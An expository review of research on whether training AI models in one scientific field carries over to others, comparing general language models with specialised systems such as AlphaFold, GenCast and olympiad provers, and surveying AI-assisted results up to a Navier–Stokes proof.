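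The training method mattered far more in other areas. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at programming and severely damaged its ability to hold a conversation and follow instructions, while reinforcement learning improved both. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Those models differed in size and training data as well as training method, so the experiment with copies of one model is better evidence.

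The planning scores should be interpreted more cautiously. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, gained fewer than five points in mathematics but rose from 10.7 to 69.3 on planning. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have scored low on planning because its answers were not in an acceptable form. If so, almost any fine-tuning would have raised the score sharply.

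This affects the study's summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on the other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. The planning score's rise from 10.7 to 65.4 is a relative gain of 511%, which makes up nearly nine-tenths of the reinforcement-learning copy's total relative gain on the four other reasoning tests. The index also becomes very large when the gain in mathematics is small. The third copy scores 741.5 for transfer to other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, but this does not make it the better model. Without the planning test, the average over science, healthcare and programming rose by 9.5 points with reinforcement learning and by 0.9 with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still does better, but the amount of transfer looks much smaller.

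Huan and colleagues think supervised fine-tuning does harm because it pulls a model towards another model's way of writing. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts and changes it less. On mathematics problems, the model's internal states shifted by an average of 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with supervised fine-tuning, on a scale specific to the study. But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation. On the conversation and instruction tests, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, but the scores were 53.2 with reinforcement learning and 21.1 with supervised fine-tuning.

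The protein experiment also used supervised training, yet general scores still rose. Its model learned one-token answers through a small adapter, in runs of about half an hour, so it had little opportunity to pick up another model's style. Imitating another model at length may harm general performance more than supervision itself does.

### Which domains benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on more subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and "simulation" (predicting what code does without running it). For each domain, they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems.

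Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other domains. They improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and table problems only when they trained on the same kind of problem. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues note that the first three domains are common in pretraining data and the others are rare. They suggest that reinforcement learning on one familiar domain brings out abilities the model already has in another, while an unfamiliar domain requires it to learn new skills.

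This would explain why earlier researchers had managed to improve models using wrong or even random answers. But Cheng and colleagues didn't vary how much of each domain the models saw in pretraining. They compared six domains that also differ in many other ways, such as the kind of answer they require. They also kept the version from each training run with the best average over all the tests, which would tend to favour versions that did well outside the domain they were trained on.

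If the explanation is right, carry-over will be weakest in sciences with little text for models to learn from, which are the ones that most need it. Those sciences would also be hard to train on directly. The Guru team started with 232,000 science questions and kept about 3,600 after removing duplicates, unreliable answers and questions of unsuitable difficulty. It also needed another language model to judge the answers, because a simple rule often couldn't.

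Choosing training problems of suitable difficulty improved performance in the training domain but reduced carry-over to others. A company that selects problems this way to excel at mathematics may therefore gain less in other fields than it would have with a looser selection, which supports The Economist's worry about jagged abilities.

### Training on several sciences at once

A developer who wants a model for all of science would normally train it on many fields together. In *Charting Empirical Laws for LLM Fine-Tuning in Scientific Multi-Discipline Learning*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and geography together. Mathematics supplied about 61% of the 3.3 million examples, while biology and geography supplied less than 2% each.

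Five adapters, each trained on one discipline, averaged 68.3% on tests of their own subjects. Simply combining the data produced averages between 66.9% and 68.7%, depending on the training method, so training on other disciplines gave almost no overall benefit. With one of these methods, a mixture of adapters, biology fell from 71.3% to 68.3% and medicine from 58.1% to 55.0%, while mathematics and chemistry hardly changed.

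The team found several ways to do better:

- **Balance.** Copying biology and geography examples until each discipline had 100,000 improved the average. Adding still more copies didn't reliably help, because the model began to memorise them.
- **Diversity.** Copying examples at random worked better than favouring those with the most specialised vocabulary, which left the model with a narrower set of questions.
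- **General instruction data.** With a single adapter, adding ordinary examples of people asking for things and getting good answers raised the science average from 67.7% to 71.2%.
- **Partial sharing.** A design in which all disciplines shared one part of the adapter and specialised in another worked better than simply enlarging the adapter.

A model trained with all of these averaged 72.8%, well above the separate adapters. It scored 82.3% in biology, compared with 71.3% for the separate adapters, and 61.3% in chemistry, compared with 53.0%. In mathematics, it scored less than a point below them.

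This does not prove that the sciences help each other when a developer mixes them properly, because the separate adapters received neither the general instruction data nor the extra copies and might have improved with them too. The instruction data contained no special scientific material, yet it raised the average more than the other sciences did. It seems to have repaired damage from the earlier fine-tuning, which had cut the model's score on a test of following instructions from 80.8% to 72.5%. The 2026 results agree here with those of Huan and colleagues, who saw a much larger drop on the same test.

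The final model also scored higher than the original on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with 73.9% against 68.8%. This is some evidence of gains beyond the training data, but MMLU includes mathematics, medicine, biology and chemistry, so the average can't show whether the model improved in subjects it hadn't trained on.

### Learning what scientists value

According to Bensinger, the sciences share, among other things, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They had language models propose hypotheses based on recent preprints, then had the scientists who wrote those preprints, 6,749 people in four fields, rate how novel, feasible and likely to be true the hypotheses were.

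The team then trained versions of Qwen3-14B to predict which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher. One version was trained on all four fields, and four others on one field each. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over the three qualities. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Field | Share of preprints | Model trained on all fields | Model trained on this field |
|---|---|---|---|
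| Biology | 68% | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| Medicine | 20% | 65.5% | 63.9% |
| Social science | 9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| Chemistry | 3% | 63.2% | 56.5% |

Chemistry benefited most clearly from training on other fields. The model trained only on chemists' ratings did worse than chance at predicting which ideas chemists would find feasible, while the general model was right 59% of the time. Ratings from biologists, doctors and social scientists evidently helped predict chemists' judgements. In biology, which had by far the most data, the specialised model predicted all three qualities better than the general one.

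Bao and colleagues conclude that field-specific models do better when data are plentiful and that a general model is useful when data are scarce. This fits biology and chemistry well but is less convincing for medicine and social science, which fall in between. Medicine supplied more than twice as many preprints as social science, yet the general model was better on average for medicine and the specialised one was slightly better for social science. Social scientists may have replied more often, or their judgements may differ more from those of biologists, who dominated the general model's training data. The survey gives some support to the second explanation, since social scientists were more willing than biologists and medical researchers to adopt an idea that was unlikely to be true.

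These results suggest that scientific judgement is partly shared across all four fields and partly specific to each, and that the shared part is most useful to a field with few examples of its own. However, predicting ratings is very different from choosing a good research problem.

### Models trained on measurements and simulations

All of these experiments used language models, but scientists also work with telescope images, spectra, sensor readings and simulations, most of which never appear as text. Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist who founded the research collaboration Polymathic AI, wants to train one model on such data from across the natural sciences. In *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026), she calls this a "polymathic" model, after polymaths, people who work in many fields.

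Ho argues that different physical systems obey the same conservation laws and have the same symmetries, so a model that has learned these in one system should learn another more easily. For example, what it learns about plasmas in a laboratory might improve its predictions about plasmas in space. Ho also argues that large language models can draw on the scientific literature but lack a grounded understanding of the physical world, while specialised systems such as AlphaFold capture one part of that world in isolation.

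The data are a serious obstacle because every instrument and simulation produces its own format. Ho proposes sorting the data into a few basic types, such as time series, images and graphs, and converting each type into tokens in a standard way. The data would come with a description of the instrument and its settings, so that the model could learn to interpret readings from different sources.

*Multiple Physics Pretraining for Physical Surrogate Models* (2023) describes an early method of this kind, which trains a single model on simulations of several physical systems that change over time. The model translates the systems' different quantities, such as pressure and velocity, into a common internal representation, then predicts each system's next state from its earlier ones. The trained model transferred to systems for which it had few examples, including some that behaved quite differently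 from those in its training data and some with an extra dimension.

Ho reports that later small and medium-sized tests in fluid dynamics also showed a benefit. Pretraining on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics, though she doesn't say by how much.

They also cover a narrow range of physics. Ocean currents and the air around a wing obey closely related equations, so moving between them is a small step compared with learning a second science. Walrus, a later model from Polymathic AI, covers more kinds of system, but all of them are continuous media such as fluids and plasmas. Transfer from fluids to genetics would be much stronger evidence for a polymathic model, because the two share no governing equation.

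To test such cases, Ho suggests pretraining one model on field A and fine-tuning it on field B, training another only on field B, and giving both the same total amount of computation. Otherwise, the first model might do better just because it trained for longer. The test is weaker when field B has little data, because the second model would have to train repeatedly on the same few examples, and almost any other data might be better than more repetition. A third model, pretrained on random or unrelated data, would show whether field A itself was useful, as the random shapes did in the protein experiment.

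Ho acknowledges that researchers have no rigorous measure of how much knowledge one discipline shares with another. She wants to map which datasets help which others, and to expand first into fields that seem likely to help those the model already covers. This plan would make little sense if every science helped every other equally, so even Ho, a leading advocate of one model for all of science, seems to expect the benefits to be uneven.

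### How much carries over

Training in one field usually helps with others, but how much depends heavily on the comparison. Mathematics training raised scores on graduate science questions by about 15 points in a model that had no earlier post-training. Protein training raised scores by an average of about 3 points in a model that had already had post-training, and essentially none of its gain in science depended on the proteins being real. The leading companies' models are more like the second model, because they have already learned to follow instructions and reason at length. They also have far more parameters than any model in these experiments, and nobody has shown whether the gains would shrink or grow at that size.

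Training on one field can help another without the reverse being true. Mathematics helped with science questions, but in the five-discipline study the sciences didn't help with mathematics. Small fields can gain the most from large ones, as chemistry did in the study of scientists' ratings, but they are also the most easily harmed when a developer mixes the data carelessly. Training on other fields seems most likely to help in fields that a model has already read a lot about and whose problems require similar reasoning. Reinforcement learning also appears safer than long training to imitate another model's solutions.

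Every main experiment with language models used a version of Qwen. In the protein study, the only model clearly independent of Qwen showed no gain. Wang and colleagues tried Llama and Mistral models first and chose Qwen partly because it improved most with scientific training. These experiments may therefore overstate how much a typical model would gain.

The training experiments support a limited form of the claim that learning one field helps with others. A company that trains a model intensively on mathematics can reasonably expect it to improve at the calculations in physics and chemistry, but to improve much less in medical knowledge. The evidence is even weaker for laboratory work, because Lab-Bench contains questions about experiments but doesn't require the model to carry any out.

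## General models and specialised systems compared on the same task

Researchers have tested general-purpose models and specialised systems on the same tasks in several fields. So far general models have caught up in contest mathematics and programming, but they remain far behind in predicting protein structures and the weather. These results bear mainly on the claim that one model could serve most of science. That would probably be true if general models matched specialised systems wherever researchers tried both; otherwise, a laboratory would still need several systems.

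### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a general model released this autumn beats a chemistry model from 2024. Specialising may have been a mistake, or the general model may have won because it is 50 times larger, cost far more to train, benefited from two years of better training methods, or could run code while it worked. A fair comparison would match the models on number of parameters, release date, access to tools, and the computing power used in training and in answering.

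Few comparisons match general and specialised systems in size or computing power. *LiveProteinBench* (2025), a test of protein science, compares general models of up to 671 billion parameters with protein-specific models of 8, 10 and 17 billion. If the general models win, size alone could be the reason. A specialised system's lead is more impressive when it was trained with far less computing power. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a leading language model.

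Training costs don't matter to a meteorologist who just wants the best forecast for tomorrow, but they do matter to a developer with a fixed budget, which has to choose between spending on one field and spending on all of them. The most useful experiment for that choice would be to take one general model, specialise a copy, give another copy the same amount of further general training, and test both on the specialised task. None of the comparisons below does this, although OpenAI's work on programming contests is a rough approximation.

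### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, worth seven points each for a maximum of 42, over two days with four and a half hours each day. In July 2024 DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, attempting millions of formal problems and learning from each proof that Lean accepted. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with a program that worked out what followed from them.

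AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. Their conditions were much easier than the students', because people first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. A year later, two general language models worked on the 2025 problems in ordinary language.

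| System | Exam | Score | Time taken or allowed | Did people translate the problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 | From 19 seconds to three days per problem | Yes |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 (gold) | Same as students | No |
| OpenAI's experimental reasoning model | 2025 | 35 (gold) | Same as students | No |

The scores come from different exams, and the general models benefited from an extra year of progress. AlphaProof also solved the hardest problem of 2024, which only five students managed, while both general models failed on the hardest problem of 2025. Two specialised systems that write proofs in Lean also attempted the 2025 problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover scored 30 after three days, and Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems, as many as the general models. The general models had therefore caught up with the specialised systems,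 and OpenAI's and DeepMind's needed no translation, but the general models weren't clearly better at finding proofs.

Deep Think and OpenAI's model weren't entirely general. DeepMind trained Deep Think further on proofs and multi-step problems, gave it a collection of good worked solutions, and included tips on olympiad problems in its instructions. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose but didn't reveal how much computing power it used. Three former medallists also had to mark the OpenAI model's proofs, whereas proofs accepted by the proof-checking software Lean don't need a human marker.

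By 2026 the general and specialised approaches had largely merged. The DeepMind system that solved nine of Erdős's problems paired language models with the proof checker Lean, and Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that software can check. If so, a general model can now do the kind of translation that people had to do for AlphaProof. The proof checker is the specialised part that remains, and any model can use it.

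### Programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes an unusually direct comparison between general and specialised systems. OpenAI developed the specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It took o1, its first general reasoning model, trained it further on programming, and added a strategy that people had designed for the contest.

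The strategy chose which programs to submit under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. The model also wrote test inputs, which the system used to group programs that gave the same outputs. The system then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones, taking the parts of the problem in turn. The strategy scored 213 points, while random submissions would have scored about 156.

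OpenAI later gave the same problems to an early version of o3, a newer general model, without the hand-made strategy. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had done the most reasoning. A gold medal at the olympiad required about 360 of 600 points. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

| System | 2024 olympiad score | Codeforces rating |
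|---|---|---|
| o1 | – | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, 50 submissions per problem | 213 | 2214 |
| o1-ioi, 10,000 submissions per problem | 362 | – |
| o3, 50 submissions per problem | 396 | 2724 |

During training, o3 learned to check its solutions. On hard problems, before submitting a fast program, it often wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs. Reinforcement learning thus produced a substitute for part of the strategy that people had designed for o1-ioi, much as the bitter lesson would predict.

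But o3 was newer and had much more reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show that specialising was a waste. Specialising put o1-ioi far ahead of o1, though the advantage lasted only until the next general model. Programming is also among the skills that OpenAI trains hardest, so o3's success is weak evidence about fields that the company neglects.

The pattern held in 2025, when OpenAI entered a group of general models in the olympiad. None of them had been trained for it, and OpenAI reported a score that would have placed sixth among 330 human contestants. OpenAI still used some extra software to choose which programs to submit.

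### What AlphaFold builds in

Protein structure is where specialised design has paid off most. AlphaFold 2 has several pieces of knowledge about proteins in its design:

1. It collects related sequences from other species and lines them up. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably in contact, because a change in one has to fit the other.
2. It keeps an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines these entries over many rounds. The calculation works on triangles, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
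3. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and its calculations don't depend on which way the whole protein is facing.
4. It feeds its prediction back into the network to improve it.

The alignment of related sequences seems to matter most. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, report that OpenDDE, a structure predictor, scored 0.938 with an alignment and 0.438 without one on 334 proteins from the FoldBench benchmark. This probably exaggerates the general effect, because ESMFold scores 0.869 from a single sequence. ESMFold uses a model trained on huge numbers of protein sequences, which supplies similar evolutionary information. Much of the built-in geometry is optional. SimpleFold uses a standard transformer without AlphaFold's table of pairs, and its largest version scores about 0.84.

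These are TM-scores, which run from 0 to 1. The scoring program lays the predicted structure over the true one, gives each amino acid a score of 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²), where d is its distance from its correct position, and averages these scores. The constant d₀ depends on the protein's length. For a chain of 150 amino acids it is about 4.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so an amino acid that far from its correct position scores 0.5, and one three times as far away scores 0.1. A TM-score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right.

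### General models on proteins

Language models do very poorly when they have to write a protein's coordinates themselves. The Calpha team gave 180 proteins of up to 300 amino acids to models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families, with no tools. The four average scores ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, while random-walk chains scored 0.138 to 0.149.

The model that learned from questions about protein folding, described in the previous section, was no real exception. Its improvement in predicting overall shape came from adding a decoder, which turns a model's internal states into a shape, and not from the protein training. Liu and colleagues reported that unmodified Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.046 when it wrote coordinates as text, while their trained model scored 0.169 with a decoder. A decoder trained on the unmodified model's internal states scored 0.174.

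Asking for coordinates may be an unfair test of what a language model knows, though, because the model has to keep hundreds of three-dimensional positions consistent with one another while writing them out as text. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave models protein sequences and asked only which stretches form helices or strands, and which amino acids far apart in the sequence end up in contact. The table shows results for 12 proteins with no closely related structure released before June 2026.

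| | Local structure correct | Predicted long-range contacts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% |
| Simple guessing | 57% | 2% |

The newer models had clearly learned something about proteins. Fable 5.2 also detected when the researchers changed an amino acid that an enzyme needs for its chemical reaction, classifying only 3 of 58 such mutants as active but all 58 sequences with the same kind of change elsewhere. The study is small, and Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run AlphaFold or any other specialised tool on the same proteins. They describe a direct comparison called PG-LLM, in which 13 general models ranked protein variants in 276 tasks. The best general model beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised one.

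It is unclear where this ability came from. Mungall and Joachimiak cite an earlier report that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could predict the next amino acid about as well as dedicated protein models, while the other companies' models tested showed little or no such ability. If general reasoning were enough, rival models of similar strength should have shown it too. Anthropic may have trained its models on more protein sequences, or trained them more effectively on the same public data.

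### Adding folding to a language model

A developer can also train a language model to predict protein structures directly. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) started from Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They froze those parameters and trained about 700 million new ones in adapters. The model processes a protein twice, and a single layer of about 45,000 parameters then outputs the position and orientation of each amino acid. The same model can answer questions about the protein in English.

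RumiFold's folding layer is tiny, but the system also takes in each protein through another specialised component, ESM-C, a separate encoder with 6 billion parameters trained on protein sequences. Calpha has a similar encoder and a much larger folding component, with about 3 billion parameters. The table compares the two systems on FoldBench, using scores from two research groups, so small gaps mean little.

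| System | TM-score | Uses an alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 0.937 | Yes |
| ESMFold | 0.871 | No |
| RumiFold | 0.840 | No |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.840 | No |
| SimpleFold, 700 million parameters | 0.832 | No |
| Calpha | 0.808 | No |
| Random chain | About 0.14 | No |

RumiFold looks level with SimpleFold on FoldBench, but some of the FoldBench proteins may resemble ones it trained on. Lu and colleagues removed close relatives of the proteins in two other test sets from the training data, and the 700-million-parameter SimpleFold scored higher on both (0.816 to 0.805 and 0.575 to 0.522). Calpha's developers also connected their encoder directly to the folding component, without the language model in between. This version scored between 0.014 and 0.047 higher on all three of their test sets. The two versions also differed in training, but there is no sign that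 the language model made the folding more accurate.

In small experiments, Lu and colleagues found that pretraining on text helped when they froze the original parameters and trained only adapters. When they trained every parameter, the advantage disappeared by 16,000 training steps. Pretraining on text seems to have given the model useful mechanisms but no lasting knowledge of proteins. Ten of the model's attention heads, which link positions in a sequence, tracked contacts between amino acids in all eight versions that Lu and colleagues examined. In the original chat model, seven of the ten had linked a token to an earlier copy of the same token. These heads are an example of a mechanism carrying over from language to proteins, but the model still needed training on about 1.6 million structures, some of them AlphaFold predictions, to learn the skill.

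The training also weakened the models' general abilities. RumiFold lost 14 to 21 percentage points on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, even though its training still included ordinary conversation. Calpha fell from 77.4% to 70.3% on part of a general exam. Improving one biological skill could also weaken another. When Lu and colleagues spent a last phase of training mostly on structure, folding improved slightly but predictions of protein function got worse. A much larger model might keep all of these skills, but at this size the model lost a good deal of general ability when it specialised.

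### Experimental evidence

Researchers in chemistry, biology and materials science spend much of their time interpreting images and measurements. *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,116 questions about such evidence, including spectra, microscope images and gels that separate proteins by size. Experts adapted the questions from published papers and their own experiments.

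Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for four science-specialised models. The best specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%.

This is weaker evidence against specialisation than it looks. All four specialised models belong to the Intern series from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the comparison covers only one developer's approach. Few other specialised models can handle the images. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of specialisation from those of differences in size, training and settings. The general group includes the newest flagship models from the richest companies, and its best model scores 17.6 points above the group's average, a larger gap than the 12.3 points between the two groups. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which makes several of the general models, though that seems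 unlikely to explain so wide a gap between the groups.

The Intern models are also specialised in a much looser sense than AlphaFold. They are broad language models with extra training in many sciences, and that training may not have addressed the main difficulty. When Han and colleagues sorted wrong answers by cause, the largest share came from misreading images, for instance taking an inexact value from a graph. Reading graphs accurately is as useful in economics as in chemistry, so a company that improves its model's vision for all customers will also raise its SEE score. A specialised system built only to read one kind of spectrum might still beat every model on the list at that task.

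### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, no general model seriously competes with specialised systems. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenCast, a DeepMind model trained on four decades of weather records. GenCast makes a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time. The centre put its own machine-learned model, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025 and reported that it was up to 20% better than the physics-based system on some measures.

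Language models may improve at many tasks without replacing specialised weather models, because weather data don't suit language models. GenCast divides the globe into a grid of 721 by 1,440 points and uses 84 values at each, so it takes about 87 million numbers to describe the atmosphere at one moment. Written out as text, that would be far more than a language model can read at once, and the forecast would be just as long.

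A specialised system can still handle a range of tasks. Microsoft's Aurora (2025) learned from many kinds of weather and climate data, and its developers then fine-tuned it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. It is a general model of the atmosphere and sea, but it has no use in genetics. Ho plans to build a polymathic model in the hope that this approach can extend much further.

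### General models that call specialised tools

In practice, someone who wants a language model to work with protein structures will let it run AlphaFold. The language model can choose the tool, prepare the input and interpret the output. The pair is poor evidence that a single model can work across many fields, since the ability to predict structures lies in AlphaFold's parameters. But for the claim that a general system could advance many fields at once, the two can be judged together as one system. A biologist who runs AlphaFold can't predict the structures unaided either, and she can still make discoveries.

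A language model that calls specialised tools is only as broad as its set of tools. AlphaFold exists because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and putting them in a public database. In a field with no such database and no good predictor, the language model would have no specialised tool to call.

Information can also be lost between the language model and the specialised tool. The language model can influence a prediction only through the inputs that the tool accepts, as the Calpha team point out, so it may be unable to pass on a hint from a scientist or a paper. It can also use the tool's output badly. Lu and colleagues tested BioReason-Pro, a language model that is given another system's predictions of what a protein does before making its own. Its predictions scored 0.655, slightly below the 0.662 for those it was given. They also gave the language model Qwen3-8B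 the internal states of a dedicated folding model. Qwen3-8B scored 0.638 at predicting function, against 0.683 for RumiFold, which had been trained to predict protein structures itself. These are small models, and a leading language model that calls AlphaFold might do much better.

Even ordinary tools have mixed effects. Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search and let all but one of them run code. All eleven improved. Gemini 4 Argon rose from 54.9% to 56.1%, and Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5%. The team attributed 708 corrected answers and 250 new mistakes to the tools. Nearly half of the new mistakes occurred because the model incorrectly combined what the tool had found with the original evidence.

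The distinction between model and tool would matter less if general models could build the tools. Anthropic says its model developed a method for predicting the protein shells of viruses, which would be an early example if the claim holds up. If a model could do this for any field with enough data, that would support both the one-method claim and the simultaneous-advance claim, even if the model never learned to predict a structure unaided.

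### What institutions have chosen

OpenAI has bet on one model for all tasks, but it has also made specialised ones. In September 2025 it released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for programming, and it has continued the line since. With the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences, it built GPT-4b micro, a small relative of GPT-4o trained mainly on protein data. Retro used it to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells, and OpenAI reported that the new versions raised the activity of stem-cell marker genes more than 50-fold in the laboratory. OpenAI kept that model for research and didn't sell it. Both models are partly consistent with OpenAI's bet because they started from a general design, but they show that the company still finds extra training in one field worthwhile.

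Some products sold as specialised run on general models. Claude for Life Sciences, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, consists of the company's ordinary models with connections to laboratory software and instructions for common tasks. Selling field-specific products is therefore weak evidence that a company doubts one general model can serve many fields.

DeepMind uses both general and specialised models. For the mathematical olympiad, it moved from the specialised AlphaProof to the general-purpose Gemini within a year. According to The Economist, many people saw its co-scientist, released in May 2026, as a change of direction, but Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's science team, calls it an expansion. Specialised work continues at Isomorphic Labs, whose updated version of AlphaFold 3 is meant to do for biochemical reactions what AlphaFold did for protein folding. This division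 fits the evidence fairly well, with general models used for text and proofs and specialised ones for molecules and weather.

Lawrence hopes to capture the physics behind Los Alamos's simulations in "one or a small number of foundation models" that would serve everything the laboratory does, but he says nobody knows whether it will work. The project also aims to produce a repeatable process for building such models, which would still let the laboratory build a separate one for each field if a single model proves impossible. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so the laboratory's scientists can use a general language model while they build their own.

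## Which fields have had AI discoveries so far

Most of the comparisons so far used tasks with known answers. The claim that one general system would advance many fields at once is about new results, and by December 2026 there were enough of these to look for a pattern. General-purpose models had produced a series of major theorems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Lean, the proof-checking software, had accepted many of them, but people had fully checked few. Physics had fewer results and more disputes, and biology had mostly leads that still needed experimental testing.

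The table lists leading examples, all from 2026 unless it gives another year.

| Field | Result and date | System | General or specialised | Human share | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, May | Unreleased OpenAI model | General | Chose the problem | Outside mathematicians |
| Mathematics | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes fluid equations, September | Unreleased OpenAI model, about 10,000 agents | General | Chose problems, moved agents, passed ideas between groups | Lean; no full human check in September |
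| Mathematics | Work on 372 problems, 6 October | Unreleased OpenAI model | General | Unclear | Lean, for many of them |
| Mathematics | Local smoothing of waves, 26 October | Unreleased OpenAI model | General | Unclear | Public, but unconfirmed at release |
| Computer science | Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | OpenAI and Anthropic models, separately | General | None in the core algorithm, according to Anthropic | Lean; human review under way |
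| Computer science | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, 6 November | Research system using an Anthropic model | General model, purpose-built software | Built the system, set the problem, checked the output | Lean; no peer review yet |
| Computer science | Valiant's conjecture, 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI models, separately | General | Unclear | Lean; no documented human check |
| Physics | Formula for gluon collisions, early 2026 | OpenAI model | General | Four physicists among the authors | Its human authors |
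| Physics | Existence of certain quantum field theories, 26 October | Unreleased OpenAI model | General | Unclear | A group led by David Gross has the materials |
| Physics | Approach to quantum gravity, 25 November | GPT-6 Astra | General | A physicist led the work | Other physicists dispute it |
| Chemistry and materials | 381,000 predicted stable crystals, 2023 | GNoME | Specialised | Designed and ran the system | Computer calculations; chemists dispute their value |
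| Biology and medicine | Drug and mechanism suggestions, 2025 | DeepMind's co-scientist | General | Set goals, ran experiments | Laboratory tests of a few suggestions |
| Biology and medicine | Possible successor to CRISPR, September | Claude | General | Disputed | Unclear |
| Biology and medicine | Leads on brain disease | GPT-Rosalind | Apparently specialised | Designed the analysis | Experts rated the leads; experiments to follow |
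| Humanities | Text of a Herculaneum scroll, 2023–24 | Ink-detection models | Specialised | Built the models, read the text | Papyrologists |
| Humanities | Author of an 1808 sketchbook | GPT-6.2 Astra | General | Posed the question, compared handwriting | The historian who posed it |

### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had been unable to say whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

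On 8 September, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced that the equations can break down. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and gets thinner and faster while its energy stays finite. OpenAI gave an unusually full account of how the work went:

1. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and other groups tried to prove the opposite.
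2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, a fluid without viscosity, and found that it can break down.
3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

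The model produced the argument, but people chose the problem, noticed which early result was promising and decided where to use the computing power. Earlier work by other mathematicians also helped. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method called forcing, which uses a term that most experts leave out, representing an outside push on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used this method, with help from Anthropic's models, to solve the forced version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI has acknowledged that they solved that version first.

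The outside force also limits OpenAI's result. Clay's official wording requires a proof of smoothness to cover fluids with no outside force, but it allows a proof of breakdown to use a smooth force, as OpenAI's does. If the proof is right, it answers the prize question as written but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the published proof is narrower than the claim OpenAI first announced.

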